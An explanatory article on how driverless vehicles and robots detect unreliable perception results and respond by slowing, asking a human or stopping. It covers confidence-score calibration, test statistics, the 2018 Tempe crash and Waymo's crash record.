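# When autonomous systems should not trust their own perception: rules for slowing, asking a human or stopping

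## What a perception system reports and what it means to downgrade a report

A perception system is the part of a robot, driverless vehicle or drone that turns raw sensor data into a description of what objects are nearby, where they are, and which space is free. The rest of the machine acts on that description. Sometimes the description is wrong, and sometimes the sensor data are too ambiguous to determine what is there, so engineers write rules for when the machine should rely on the description less. Downgrading a perception result means giving it less influence over the machine's actions because it may be wrong. The machine can then slow down, hand control to simpler software, ask a person, or stop.

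Rules for when an autonomous system should distrust its perception need a way to detect unreliable results and something better for the system to do than carry on. The detection methods come mostly from machine learning and statistics, and the alternative actions come mostly from control engineering and safety standards, especially those for road vehicles.

### From sensor data to action

Most driverless vehicles divide driving into stages. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists five: sensing, perception, prediction of what other road users will do, planning of a path, and control of the steering, throttle and brakes. A camera records colour and texture but gives distance only indirectly. Lidar times the echoes of laser pulses to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar does much the same with radio waves. Its data are sparser, but it measures speed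 as well as range, and bad weather affects it less.

Perception software then has to detect, classify and track objects. Detection means finding that something occupies a region of the image or point cloud. Classification assigns it to a category, such as cyclist or traffic cone. Tracking links detections over time into one object with a history and a speed.

Designers often run several detectors because every sensor has gaps. The racing car in *Head-to-Head autonomous racing at the limits of handling in the A2RL challenge* (2026) searches its lidar data twice, once with a clustering method and once with a neural network, and uses radar to cover the blind spots that its rear wing creates. A detection can also be out of date by the time the system has computed it, since a car at 50 km/h covers 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second. The tracker in *A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection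 and Tracking in Autonomous Racing* (2026) corrects for this delay.

In city traffic the output is a long list. The robotaxi company Waymo uses a module that splits the scene into dozens of objects, among them pedestrians, fire hydrants, traffic cones and the road surface, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. One entry in such a list might look like this (the numbers are invented):

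| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Class | pedestrian |
| Confidence score | 0.62 |
| Box | 0.6 m wide, 1.7 m tall, 31 m ahead, 3 m to the right of the car's centre line |
| Track | no. 412, five frames old, moving left at 1.3 m/s |

This pedestrian is three metres to the right, outside the car's path, but the track shows them walking left at 1.3 metres per second. A car at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) reaches the spot in 2.2 seconds. In that time the pedestrian covers 2.9 metres and ends up almost exactly in front of the bumper. An error in the speed estimate can therefore do as much harm here as an error in the box.

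Kapse points out that detectors typically pass on only a box and a class, without the surrounding context. The planner therefore receives no information that the figure is half behind a van or may be a reflection in a shop window. Perception errors also affect later stages. In Kapse's example, a misread traffic light leads to a wrong path and possibly to a collision.

Some systems produce no such list. In an end-to-end system, a single learned model maps sensor data straight to driving commands. An early example is ALVINN, a road-following vehicle from 1989, which fed a camera image of 30 by 32 units and a coarser laser range map into a small neural network that output a steering direction. An end-to-end system has no entry reading "pedestrian, 0.62" to question, so any check has to work on the raw input, the inside of the network or the proposed motion. Waymo (2026) gives this opacity as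 its reason for avoiding a pure end-to-end design, and has added a separate safety system that monitors every trajectory its driving software proposes. Waymo's own design is still a mixture, because one component, described in *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025), fuses camera, lidar and radar data into both objects and embeddings, which are strings of numbers that carry information to later stages without a human-readable label.

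### Missed objects, false alarms and the confidence score

A missed object, or false negative, is a real object that the system does not report. A false alarm, or false positive, is a reported object, fault or danger that is not there, such as a "vehicle" that is actually steam from a manhole.

The two errors trade off against each other through the confidence score, a number meant to indicate how likely a model's output is to be correct. A detector produces many weak candidates in every frame, and the software discards those that score below a cut-off. The pedestrian in the table, who scores 0.62, reaches the planner if the cut-off is 0.5, but if it is 0.7 the planner receives an empty road. If the cut-off is too low, the planner also receives shadows and bin bags labelled as pedestrians. A score of 0.62 means a 62 per cent chance that the object is a pedestrian only if the model is well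 calibrated, meaning that its confidence scores match how often it is right.

Missed objects are the harder problem because they have no score, so a rule based only on low-scoring detections will never catch them. Downgrading therefore also has to apply to the report's implied claim that a stretch of road is free.

When a car downgrades a report of a pedestrian, it chooses a speed and path that will be acceptable whether or not the pedestrian is real, so safety no longer depends on the report being correct. Driving on as before would treat the road as certainly empty, while braking as hard as possible on a score of 0.62 would treat the pedestrian as certainly real and put whoever is driving behind at some risk.

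### Two kinds of uncertainty

On a rainy evening, an object eighty metres away may cover only a dozen camera pixels, which could fit a pedestrian or a post about equally well. No amount of training data would let the model tell which it is from this image alone. Statisticians call uncertainty that comes from noise or ambiguity in the data aleatoric.

If a perception model's training data contained no stilt walkers, the model may well label a street performer on stilts as a "pole" with a high score, even in a sharp, sunlit image. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning it comes from a lack of knowledge, and adding a few hundred pictures of stilt walkers to the training data would probably remove it.

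The two cases call for different remedies. A second look helps when the figure is only a dozen pixels, because it grows as the car gets closer and lidar may pick up its outline. A second look at the stilt walker is likely to produce the same wrong answer for the same reason, so ten frames that agree provide little more evidence than one.

The two kinds of uncertainty are harder to separate than the textbook distinction suggests. In the robotics survey *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note that an image can show an object's shape while leaving its mass and friction uncertain, and that surfaces hidden from the sensor remain unknown. More training would at best improve the guess about a particular mug, whereas a small push shows directly how it responds to force. Engineers usually need to know whether another measurement or more training would reduce the uncertainty, and only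 the measurement is available while the machine is moving.

### Operational design domain, fallback and minimal risk condition

When the automation can't continue as normal, someone or something has to take over. For road vehicles, the usual vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known to engineers as J3016. SAE is an association of engineers, and J3016 is a voluntary document that defines terms but imposes no requirements.

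A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions its makers designed it for, including places, roads, traffic, weather and times of day. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. The boundary of a domain can be blurry. In another example, a highway system that requires clearly visible lane lines uses its map, its other sensors and the car in front to get through a short stretch where the lines have faded. When the lines later disappear for longer, the system asks the human to take over.

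Fallback is the response to a failure that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving, or to an exit from the operational design domain. A person who performs the fallback may continue driving manually or bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which SAE defines as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. An automated system that performs the fallback brings the vehicle to this condition.

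SAE counts even an emergency reaction to an object as normal operation. A single doubtful detection is not a failure or an exit from the domain, so a lot of downgrading happens before fallback in SAE's strict sense begins. Roboticists use "fallback" more loosely, for whatever takes over when normal operation should not continue.

SAE grades automation from level 0 to level 5, and the duty to perform the fallback shifts between levels 2 and 4:

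- At level 2 the system steers and controls speed, while the driver watches the road, supervises throughout and performs the fallback at once when the need arises.
- At level 3 the system does all the driving within its domain. The human need not watch the road but must be ready to perform the fallback when the system issues a request to intervene. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. If a radar fails, for instance, it slows down during those seconds.
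- At level 4 the system performs the fallback itself and reaches a minimal risk condition without help. A city vehicle with a fault might switch on its hazard lights, pull over, park and call for assistance.

The design assigns these roles, regardless of what people actually do. Someone who doesn't watch the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver.

It is less clear how good a stop has to be. A 2022 post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society pointed out that the definition of a minimal risk condition can be circular. If it means whatever stop a given system can manage, then a car that can only halt in its own lane always achieves it, and so counts as level 4 because of its limits. The post proposed separate terms for the stop a system can attain and the stop people should expect of it, given the road and the rest of the vehicle. International rules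 have not settled where the vehicle should stop either. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on June 24, 2026. Under the proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle comes to a full stop with its parking brake on, and may stop in its lane, on the shoulder or in the nearest parking spot.

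### The possible responses, in order

Between full reliance on a perception result and a parked car there are several intermediate steps. This is the order in which they cut back the machine's freedom to act on its own perception:

1. Accept the output and act on it as usual.
2. Slow down or widen the margins. The machine leaves more room around the doubtful object, or keeps to a speed at which it can stop within the space it has measured well. After a failure, some vehicles can finish the trip this way, at lower speed or only on certain kinds of road.
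3. Switch to a simpler controller, which does less and depends on fewer of the suspect data. A drone whose camera-based positioning fails can still hold its height and keep level with a barometer and gyroscopes.
4. Ask a human. This may be the person in the driver's seat or somebody giving remote assistance, which is advice from a distance to a vehicle that continues to drive itself. In SAE's example, a vehicle stops for an object that seems too large to drive over, and a remote assistant looks through its cameras, recognises an empty bag and tells it to proceed.
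5. Stop. Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) prefers parking outside the traffic lane, with a controlled stop in the vehicle's path where parking is impossible or less safe. Several redundant sensors reporting conflicting information is one of its reasons for stopping in the path.

A machine can skip steps on this list, and often it has to. A car that travels at speed v, reacts after a delay t and brakes at a deceleration a needs a distance of vt + v²/2a to stop. At 50 km/h, with a delay of half a second and braking at 6 m/s², it needs 23 metres, of which 7 are covered during the delay and 16 under braking. If the pedestrian is 31 metres ahead, as in the earlier example, the car can travel another 8 metres, which takes about 0.6 seconds, before it must start its response in order to stop in time. At ten frames per second, that is enough time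 to capture five or six more frames of the object, but not to ask a human for help.

A car already travelling at 30 km/h at the same spot would need only 10 metres to stop and would have 2.5 seconds to spare. The main benefit of slowing down is more time to gather better evidence.

Stopping comes last because it abandons the trip. It is not always the safest choice, since a car stopped in a fast lane is also a hazard.

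### Why the score alone cannot choose the response

An autonomous system should respond to doubt about a detection to the extent that settling the doubt would change what the system should do. Suppose a car detects a pedestrian with a score of 0.62 behind a long concrete wall. The car should drive on whether or not the pedestrian is real, so it doesn't need to resolve the doubt. The same score in the car's path is serious, because the right action there depends heavily on whether the pedestrian is real.

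What matters in a scene depends on the plan as much as on the place. Someone could come through a gate in a wall or step out from behind a parked car. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-CEO, told Understanding AI that "milliseconds really matter" when an object appears from behind a parked car. A planner therefore has to account for everything that could enter the path during the seconds the plan covers, including things no sensor has detected yet. Similarly, uncertainty about how slippery a mug is makes no difference while a robot arm moves past it, but matters a great deal when the arm lifts it.

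A change of plan can also make an existing uncertainty much more important. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society post describes an automated car that loses critical sensors when it hits a deer. The state of the shoulder, which hardly mattered while the car was keeping to its lane, becomes the most important thing to know once the car has to pull over. But the car may no longer be able to detect whether the way there is clear. Stopping in the traffic lane may then be its best option, even though the road has a good shoulder and the car is otherwise able to reach it.

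## Why a correct result on a test frame does not show that deployment is safe

Developers test perception software mostly on recorded frames. People label the objects in each frame, and the test score reflects how often the software's output matches their labels. A good score supports deployment only under further assumptions, any of which can fail while the score stays high. Software that finds a pedestrian in one frame must also find them in the next frames. The detections must come early enough in the few seconds when the machine is approaching the pedestrian, and the tracker and planner must use them well. The encounters in the test must also resemble the ones a whole fleet will meet.

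### Counting encounters instead of frames

Suppose a developer runs a detector on 10,000 frames that each contain a pedestrian, and it misses none. The true miss rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p and the frames are independent of one another, a clean run of n frames has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit, at 95 per cent confidence, is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

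(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. For 10,000 frames the limit is 0.03 per cent, or one miss in about 3,300 frames.

Suppose the frames come from 200 encounters, with 50 frames each. At ten frames per second, each encounter lasts five seconds, and all 50 frames show the same person in the same coat under the same street lamp. The detector will probably succeed in most of the 50 or fail in most of them, depending on how well it handles that coat in that light. In the extreme case, where whole encounters succeed or fail together, the test contains 200 independent results. The limit is then 3/200, or 1.5 per cent per encounter, which is fifty times higher.

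Most tests lie somewhere in between. Survey statisticians estimate an effective sample size as N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where N is the number of frames, m the number per encounter and ρ the correlation between two frames of the same encounter. The formula is only a rough guide when there are no misses. It gives the 10,000 frames an effective sample size of about 390 if ρ is 0.5, and about 1,700 if ρ is 0.1. Results on neighbouring frames are correlated in practice. *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness* (2019) tested 24 image classifiers on video and found that two frames were more likely to be both classified correctly the closer together they were in time.

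If a fleet meets 100,000 pedestrians a day, an upper limit of 1.5 per cent on the miss rate still allows up to 1,500 missed pedestrians daily. Most of those misses would do no harm, since most pedestrians stay out of the car's path. To lower the limit to one in a million, a developer needs three million encounters without a miss, and recording more frames of each encounter hardly helps. The encounters also have to be a fair sample of future encounters. Tests on two hundred sunny afternoons in one suburb provide very little evidence of how well the system detects pedestrians in rain.

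### How results change between similar frames

Neighbouring frames add little evidence, but a network can still succeed on one and fail on the next. In one driving sequence in *Deflickering Vision-Based Occupancy Networks through Lightweight Spatio-Temporal Correlation* (2025), a pedestrian walks along the pavement behind plants that sometimes hide them. SurroundOcc, a network that labels the space around a car as free or filled, misses the pedestrian in frames 7 and 9 but detects them in frame 8, so a test on frame 8 alone would record a success.

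Such flicker is common because a single-image detector scores each frame without using earlier ones. *Albireo* (2026), which describes a system for detecting objects in video, lists partial obstruction, motion blur, and changes in light and size as reasons why a visible object's score can drop below the cut-off from one frame to the next. A tracker can make the gap longer. If it deletes an object after one missed frame and needs three new detections before it reports the object again, one miss removes the object for three frames. At ten frames per second and 50 km/h, the car covers 4.2 metres in that time.

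*Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (Shankar, Dave and colleagues, 2019) is the classic measurement of this effect. The researchers took one frame from each of 3,139 videos, along with up to ten frames before and ten after it, covering about 0.3 seconds on either side. Four people checked the pairs of frames and removed those that looked different or had wrong labels. The researchers then tested 45 classifiers, counting a set as correct only if the classifier got every frame right. Median accuracy was 16 percentage points lower than on the single frames in one dataset and 10 points lower in the other. One of the stronger classifiers fell from 84.8 to 70.2 per cent. Three object detectors lost a median of 14 points of mean average precision (mAP), a score that rewards finding real objects and penalises false alarms, averaged over categories. Extra training on noisy or blurred images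 hardly helped.

These drops look larger than the error on a typical frame because they are based on the worst of about twenty frames. Shankar and colleagues report that the best classifiers lost only about 3 per cent in *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness*. The worst-frame figure matters for a system that might brake, or cancel braking, because of a single frame. Several misses in a row are a greater danger for a system that bridges short gaps in detection.

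Newer and much larger models have reduced the problem but not removed it. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) shifted the view by a single pixel, which equals a turn of about 0.03 degrees for a camera with 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view. They tested DINOv2, an image model trained on a very large collection, and for 6.5 per cent of images they found a one-pixel shift that changed the predicted category. A random one-pixel shift changed it 2.4 per cent of the time. The model's internal description of the image was less stable, which matters when other software uses that description as its input. For almost 40 per cent of images, some one-pixel shift changed which other picture in the same category had the most similar description. Models that answer questions about pictures have the same weakness. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), small shifts or crops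 changed the answer on 16 to 17 per cent of images.

As a drone moves, the whole scene shifts in its camera image, so the label at a given pixel can change without any error. Jamwal (2026), in *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion*, corrected for this by using depth maps and camera positions to match points on the ground between frames. About 26 per cent of the matched points still changed label between one sampled frame and the next, compared with 30 per cent before the correction. Jamwal also measured how well the labels of each spot agreed over time. The average was 0.957 out of 1, but this is weak evidence of stability because the average spot appeared in only about 1.5 frames, and a spot that appears once automatically gets a perfect score.

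In the closest recent counterpart to the 2019 work, *Beyond Benchmarks*, Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026) tested three traffic-sign recognition models on video from night drives in India. The models score well on a set of still images taken from that video. The researchers scored detection with mAP@50, which counts a predicted box as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover.

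| Model | Still images | Video |
|---|---|---|
| LENS-Net | 94.5 | 65.7 |
| YOLO-TS | 90.8 | 70.5 |
| YOLO-LLTS | 90.0 | 60.5 |

The best model on stills is no longer the best on video. Flicker probably explains only part of the loss, because the image set excluded frames with severe glare or motion blur. Both causes make a score on stills overestimate performance on the road. Mishra and colleagues' own system also ran slower in a moving car, where detection and tracking took 66 milliseconds per frame, up from 37 in the laboratory on the same type of computer.

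### Finding the object before it is too late to stop

A detector can succeed in most frames of an encounter and still detect the object too late for the car to stop. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), a paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues therefore judged detectors by distance. A simulated car approaches a stop sign at 30 mph (48 km/h). With a reaction time of one second and dry asphalt, it needs about 26 metres to stop, and it covers half of that distance during the reaction time. With a third of the friction, a value the researchers use for wet asphalt, it needs 51 metres.

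Five common detectors processed the camera images, and the researchers averaged their confidence scores for the sign. To pass, the average had to reach 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres away and then stay there. They tried 972 combinations of cloud, rain, fog, sun position and obstructions, then 1,056 more that included harsher weather and altered signs. Many combinations passed. Of the weather settings, fog and a low or set sun did the most damage. The failures that the researchers describe in detail include these:

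| Conditions | Average score at 25.55 m | Distance at which it reached 0.75 and stayed there |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day, parked ambulance hides part of the sign | about 0 | 13.5 m |
| Rainy night, same ambulance | about 0 | 12.5 m |
| Heavy rain, fog, low sun, tree in front of the sign | 0.70 | 8 m |
| Sign with altered colour and texture, thick fog, low sun | 0.02 | 11 to 12 m |

On the clear day with the ambulance, a car that responds 13.5 metres from the sign travels 13.4 metres during its one-second reaction time, so it starts to brake when it is almost level with the sign. The same detectors would look excellent on a set of test frames taken at ten metres.

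The researchers also drove a real car towards a stop sign with a person standing partly in front of it. At 10 mph, the average score stayed high from 28 metres to about 12, dropped from 0.85 to 0.15 at around 10 metres, and recovered at 7, just before the stopping distance of 6. At 25 mph, the score stayed near zero until after the car passed its stopping distance of 19 metres. All five detectors missed the sign throughout, so checking for disagreement between them would not have raised an alarm.

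These results are better evidence of how detection fails than of how often it fails. The table contains some of the worst cases, and the real-world evidence comes from only two drives. The detectors were general-purpose models that used only camera images, whereas a robotaxi also has maps and lidar. The simulator also leaves out motion blur. The test was lenient in one respect, because it used the dry-road stopping distance even in heavy rain.

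### What average accuracy leaves out

A test that counts frames gives the most weight to whatever stays in view longest. A car that records ten frames per second while waiting at a red light for a minute collects 600 frames of a person standing on the corner. A child who runs out from between parked cars may appear in only ten frames. A detector that misses the child in all ten but finds the person in all 600 would score 98.4 per cent on these frames.

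Standard scores also don't account for where an object is. Missing a cyclist in front of the bumper lowers a detector's score as much as missing one behind a fence. Task-aware risk estimates are meant to fix this by weighting each error by its effect on the vehicle's plan. Objects in the vehicle's path may also be harder to detect than average, because the dangerous ones often come into view late. *TRIM* (2026), which proposes a monitor for lidar detectors, warns that a detector can miss a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle while it otherwise appears reliable.

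An average can also hide poor performance in particular conditions. Mishra and colleagues tested their own system on four videos. It labelled 75 per cent of signs correctly in dense city traffic, but only 37 per cent in a video of signs with unfamiliar shapes or meanings. Across all four videos, the figure is about 73 per cent, because 85 per cent of the signs come from the city video. That figure would barely change if the system got every unfamiliar sign wrong.

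### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test vehicle of Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier. The National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed what the software made of her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
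|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and unknown object | switches between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
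| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The woman was walking steadily across the road, as her successive positions would have shown. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her tracking history and predicted her path without it. It assumed that an unknown object was standing still, and that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would probably follow the lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

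At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and avoiding her would have taken harder braking than the design allowed. In such an emergency the software waited one second before braking, to confirm the danger or give the human operator time to take over. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, a collision was still unavoidable within the braking limits, so the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

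The car still had enough room to stop 3.9 seconds before impact, when it was 74 metres away. Braking within the software's limits (deceleration of up to 7 m/s², increasing by no more than 5 m/s² each second) would have stopped it in about 42 metres, or 52 with a half-second delay. By 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 22 metres remained. Braking at 7 m/s² could then have cut the impact speed to roughly 17 mph if it had taken effect at once, but with the limit on how fast braking could increase, the car would still have been doing about 35 mph. The one-second delay therefore mattered less than the four seconds of wrong predictions before it.

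A test that checked only whether the sensors had detected something at her position would have counted most of those 5.6 seconds as successes. A classification test would have exposed the problem better, though even a wrong label might not have been fatal if the software had kept her tracking history. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep that history and to brake as hard as its limits allowed, even when braking could only make a collision less severe.

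Other safeguards failed besides the perception software. The NTSB told the Senate Commerce Committee that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system. The operator had been streaming a television programme on a phone. Uber's system also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, a car with that braking active avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

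### What a fleet's driving record can show

A developer could skip test frames, which are weak evidence of safety, and count crashes instead, but this would take many miles of driving. A crash record covers perception, planning and fallback together, in encounters that nobody selected. It counts collisions with objects the system detected, but not detection failures that the planner handles safely.

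Uber's test fleet had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, for a total of about 560,000 miles. By the rule of three, even a perfect record over that distance would have been compatible with more than five deaths per million miles, while US drivers have about one per hundred million.

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016), at RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to be driven to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars kill no more often, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would require data on about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take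 some 8.8 billion miles of driving. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish how safe the cars were before they went into service.

Waymo's commercial fleet has since approached the smaller of those distances, driving 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car by the end of June 2026, across Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Per mile, they were also in 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths and 93 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

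Waymo made this comparison itself, which is a reason for caution, but it used crash reports that US law obliges it to file and publishes their identifiers so that others can repeat the count. The human figures come from police records for the same kinds of road, with more weight on the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. The largest correction assumes that 32 per cent of human injury crashes never reach the police. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's advantage would still be about 74 per cent, so the result doesn't depend on it. The comparison of serious crashes has no such correction. Outside support comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, which made its own assessment of which crashes were serious enough for a police report. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*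 reports 64 such crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars in about 50 million miles.

This is strong evidence that Waymo's service, as it ran in those cities, injures fewer people than human drivers would. The evidence on deaths is weaker because Waymo's headline figures combine them with serious injuries, and that whole category contains only about three crashes, against 58 expected from human drivers. The comparison also leaves out freeways, crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, and cars hit while properly parked. It also omits cases where a car blocks an ambulance or brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, unless the car is hit.

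A low crash rate doesn't mean that the perception system rarely errs, because other drivers swerve, pedestrians step back, and a second sensor picks up what the first one missed. A system can also have a low average crash rate and still have a specific fault, such as the ones behind Waymo's recalls. The record is evidence about the software, sensors and streets that produced it. It doesn't show that another company's different design is safe, and a major software update weakens it even for Waymo. Waymo describes the comparison as retrospective and uses a separate safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, to decide whether its system is ready for the road.

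## What a confidence score measures

A fleet's crash record summarizes millions of miles, but a car approaching a pedestrian has only its own software's output to judge by. Within that output, the confidence score looks most like a measure of doubt. How far a downgrading rule can rely on the score depends on how the software computes it and which errors produce a score at all.

### Where the number comes from

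A classifier is a network that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes. Its last layer produces one raw number z per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into shares that add up to one:

share of class k = e^(zₖ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(z_K))

Suppose the logits for a figure at the roadside are 2.0 for "pedestrian", 1.2 for "post" and 0.2 for "cyclist". Their exponentials are 7.39, 3.32 and 1.22, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.62, 0.28 and 0.10. Most systems use the largest share as the confidence score, according to *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025).

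The shares add up to one, as probabilities must, but *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) points out that this doesn't guarantee they are well calibrated. The softmax also has to divide that total among the classes on its list. The stilt walker from the first section can get a score near one for "pole" just because every other class fits even worse.

A detector's score for each candidate box has to reflect both whether the box contains an object and what kind of object it is. Many older versions of YOLO, a family of detectors, give each box an objectness score, which rates whether it contains any object, and multiply it by a class score. For example, an objectness score of 0.80 and a pedestrian score of 0.775 give a final score of 0.62. Newer versions drop the objectness score and compute a separate score for each class with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Other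 designs add "background" to the softmax as one more class. A score of 0.62 can therefore mean different things in different detectors.

### Calibration and its error measure

A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p, a fraction p of its predictions with score p are correct. For a detection, "correct" usually means that the class is right and the predicted box overlaps the true box with an intersection over union of at least 0.5, as in mAP@50. Tests on nuScenes, a driving dataset common in 3D detection, use the distance between the centres of the predicted and true boxes instead of their overlap.

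The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts N predictions into bins by score, and compares the average score in each bin with the share of correct predictions there:

ECE = Σ (nᵦ/N) × |share correct in bin b − average score in bin b|

where nᵦ is the number of predictions in bin b. Here is an invented example with 1,000 detections:

| Scores in the bin | Detections | Average score | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
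|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 300 | 0.50 | 135 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 300 | 0.70 | 180 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 400 | 0.92 | 308 | 0.77 | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.105. On average, the scores are about ten percentage points too high, and the gap is widest among the detections a planner would rely on most.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee useful scores. Of the 1,000 detections, 623 are correct, so a detector that gave every box a score of 0.623 would have an ECE of zero. Yet no cut-off could separate its correct detections from its incorrect ones.

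### Temperature scaling

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reported that modern networks had become overconfident. On a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5 per cent, against 4.9 per cent for an older five-layer design. The deeper network was more accurate, but its scores had risen faster than its accuracy. Training rewards higher scores even after the network classifies almost every training image correctly, so the scores keep rising. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some newer designs were both very accurate and well calibrated, so large networks are not always overconfident.

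The remedy that Guo and colleagues recommended is temperature scaling, which has four steps:

1. Train the network as usual, then freeze it.
2. Run it on labelled images that it has not seen in training, and store the logits.
3. Find the one number T, the temperature, that makes the true labels of those images most probable when every logit is divided by T.
4. In use, divide the logits by T before applying the softmax.

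With T = 2, the logits in the example become 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1, and the pedestrian's score falls from 0.62 to 0.48. Dividing all the logits by the same positive number never changes the order of the classes, so "pedestrian" still comes first and accuracy stays the same. Finding T takes a fraction of a second, and using it takes one division per logit. The method cut the deep network's ECE from 16.5 to 1.3 per cent.

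For a detector with a single sigmoid score per box, temperature scaling doesn't change the ranking of the boxes, so any cut-off on the new scores keeps the same boxes as some cut-off on the old ones. Rescaling makes the score easier to interpret, which matters when a planner weighs it against the drawbacks of braking, but it adds no information about which detections are wrong.

### Ensembles and dropout sampling

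An ensemble adds information. Developers train several networks on the same data from different random starting points, and the system averages their outputs. Suppose three of five networks give the stilt walker a score of 0.9 for "pole" and the other two give 0.2, for an average of 0.62. For a blurred post in the rain, all five might give 0.62. The disagreement over the stilt walker suggests a lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty), while the agreement on the post suggests an ambiguous image (aleatoric uncertainty). However, networks that share training data also share its gaps, so they may all agree on the wrong answer.

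Dropout sampling gets a similar effect from one network. The system processes the same image several times, switching off a different random set of units each time, and averages the results.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared these methods under distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained or tested on and those it meets in use. They distorted the photographs of the ImageNet collection in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each:

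| Method | Median ECE | ECE exceeded in the worst quarter of cases | Runs per image | Networks stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.102 | 0.164 | 1 | 1 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.072 | 0.129 | 1 | 1 |
| Dropout sampling | 0.043 | 0.109 | 128 | 1 |
| Ensemble | 0.032 | 0.053 | 10 | 10 |

Calibration worsened with every method as the distortions grew stronger. Temperature scaling lost much of its benefit because a temperature that suits clean images is too small for blurred ones. Calibration worsened least with ensembles, and Ovadia and colleagues found that five networks gave most of the gain.

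Even five networks can take too long to run on a moving machine. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) reports that YOLOv8x, a large detector, takes 0.15 to 0.17 seconds per frame on a laptop's graphics chip. A car at 50 km/h covers a little over two metres in that time. Five such networks running one after another would take about 0.8 seconds, during which the car would travel 11 metres. The car in the first section had only 0.6 seconds before it had to respond to the pedestrian 31 metres ahead. Faster chips shorten the delay, and running the networks in parallel removes most of it but requires about five times the hardware and power.

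### How well calibrated detectors are now

Ensembles are also harder to combine in detection than in classification. Classifiers all score the same list of classes, so their scores are simple to average, but detectors produce different sets of boxes, and the software first has to work out which boxes belong together. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) tested six-member ensembles on nuScenes, where traffic cones and barriers often stand close together, and the merging step combined neighbouring objects into one. For a camera-based 3D detector, accuracy fell from 38 to 33 per cent mAP, and calibration was slightly worse than with no correction. Dropout sampling did no better.

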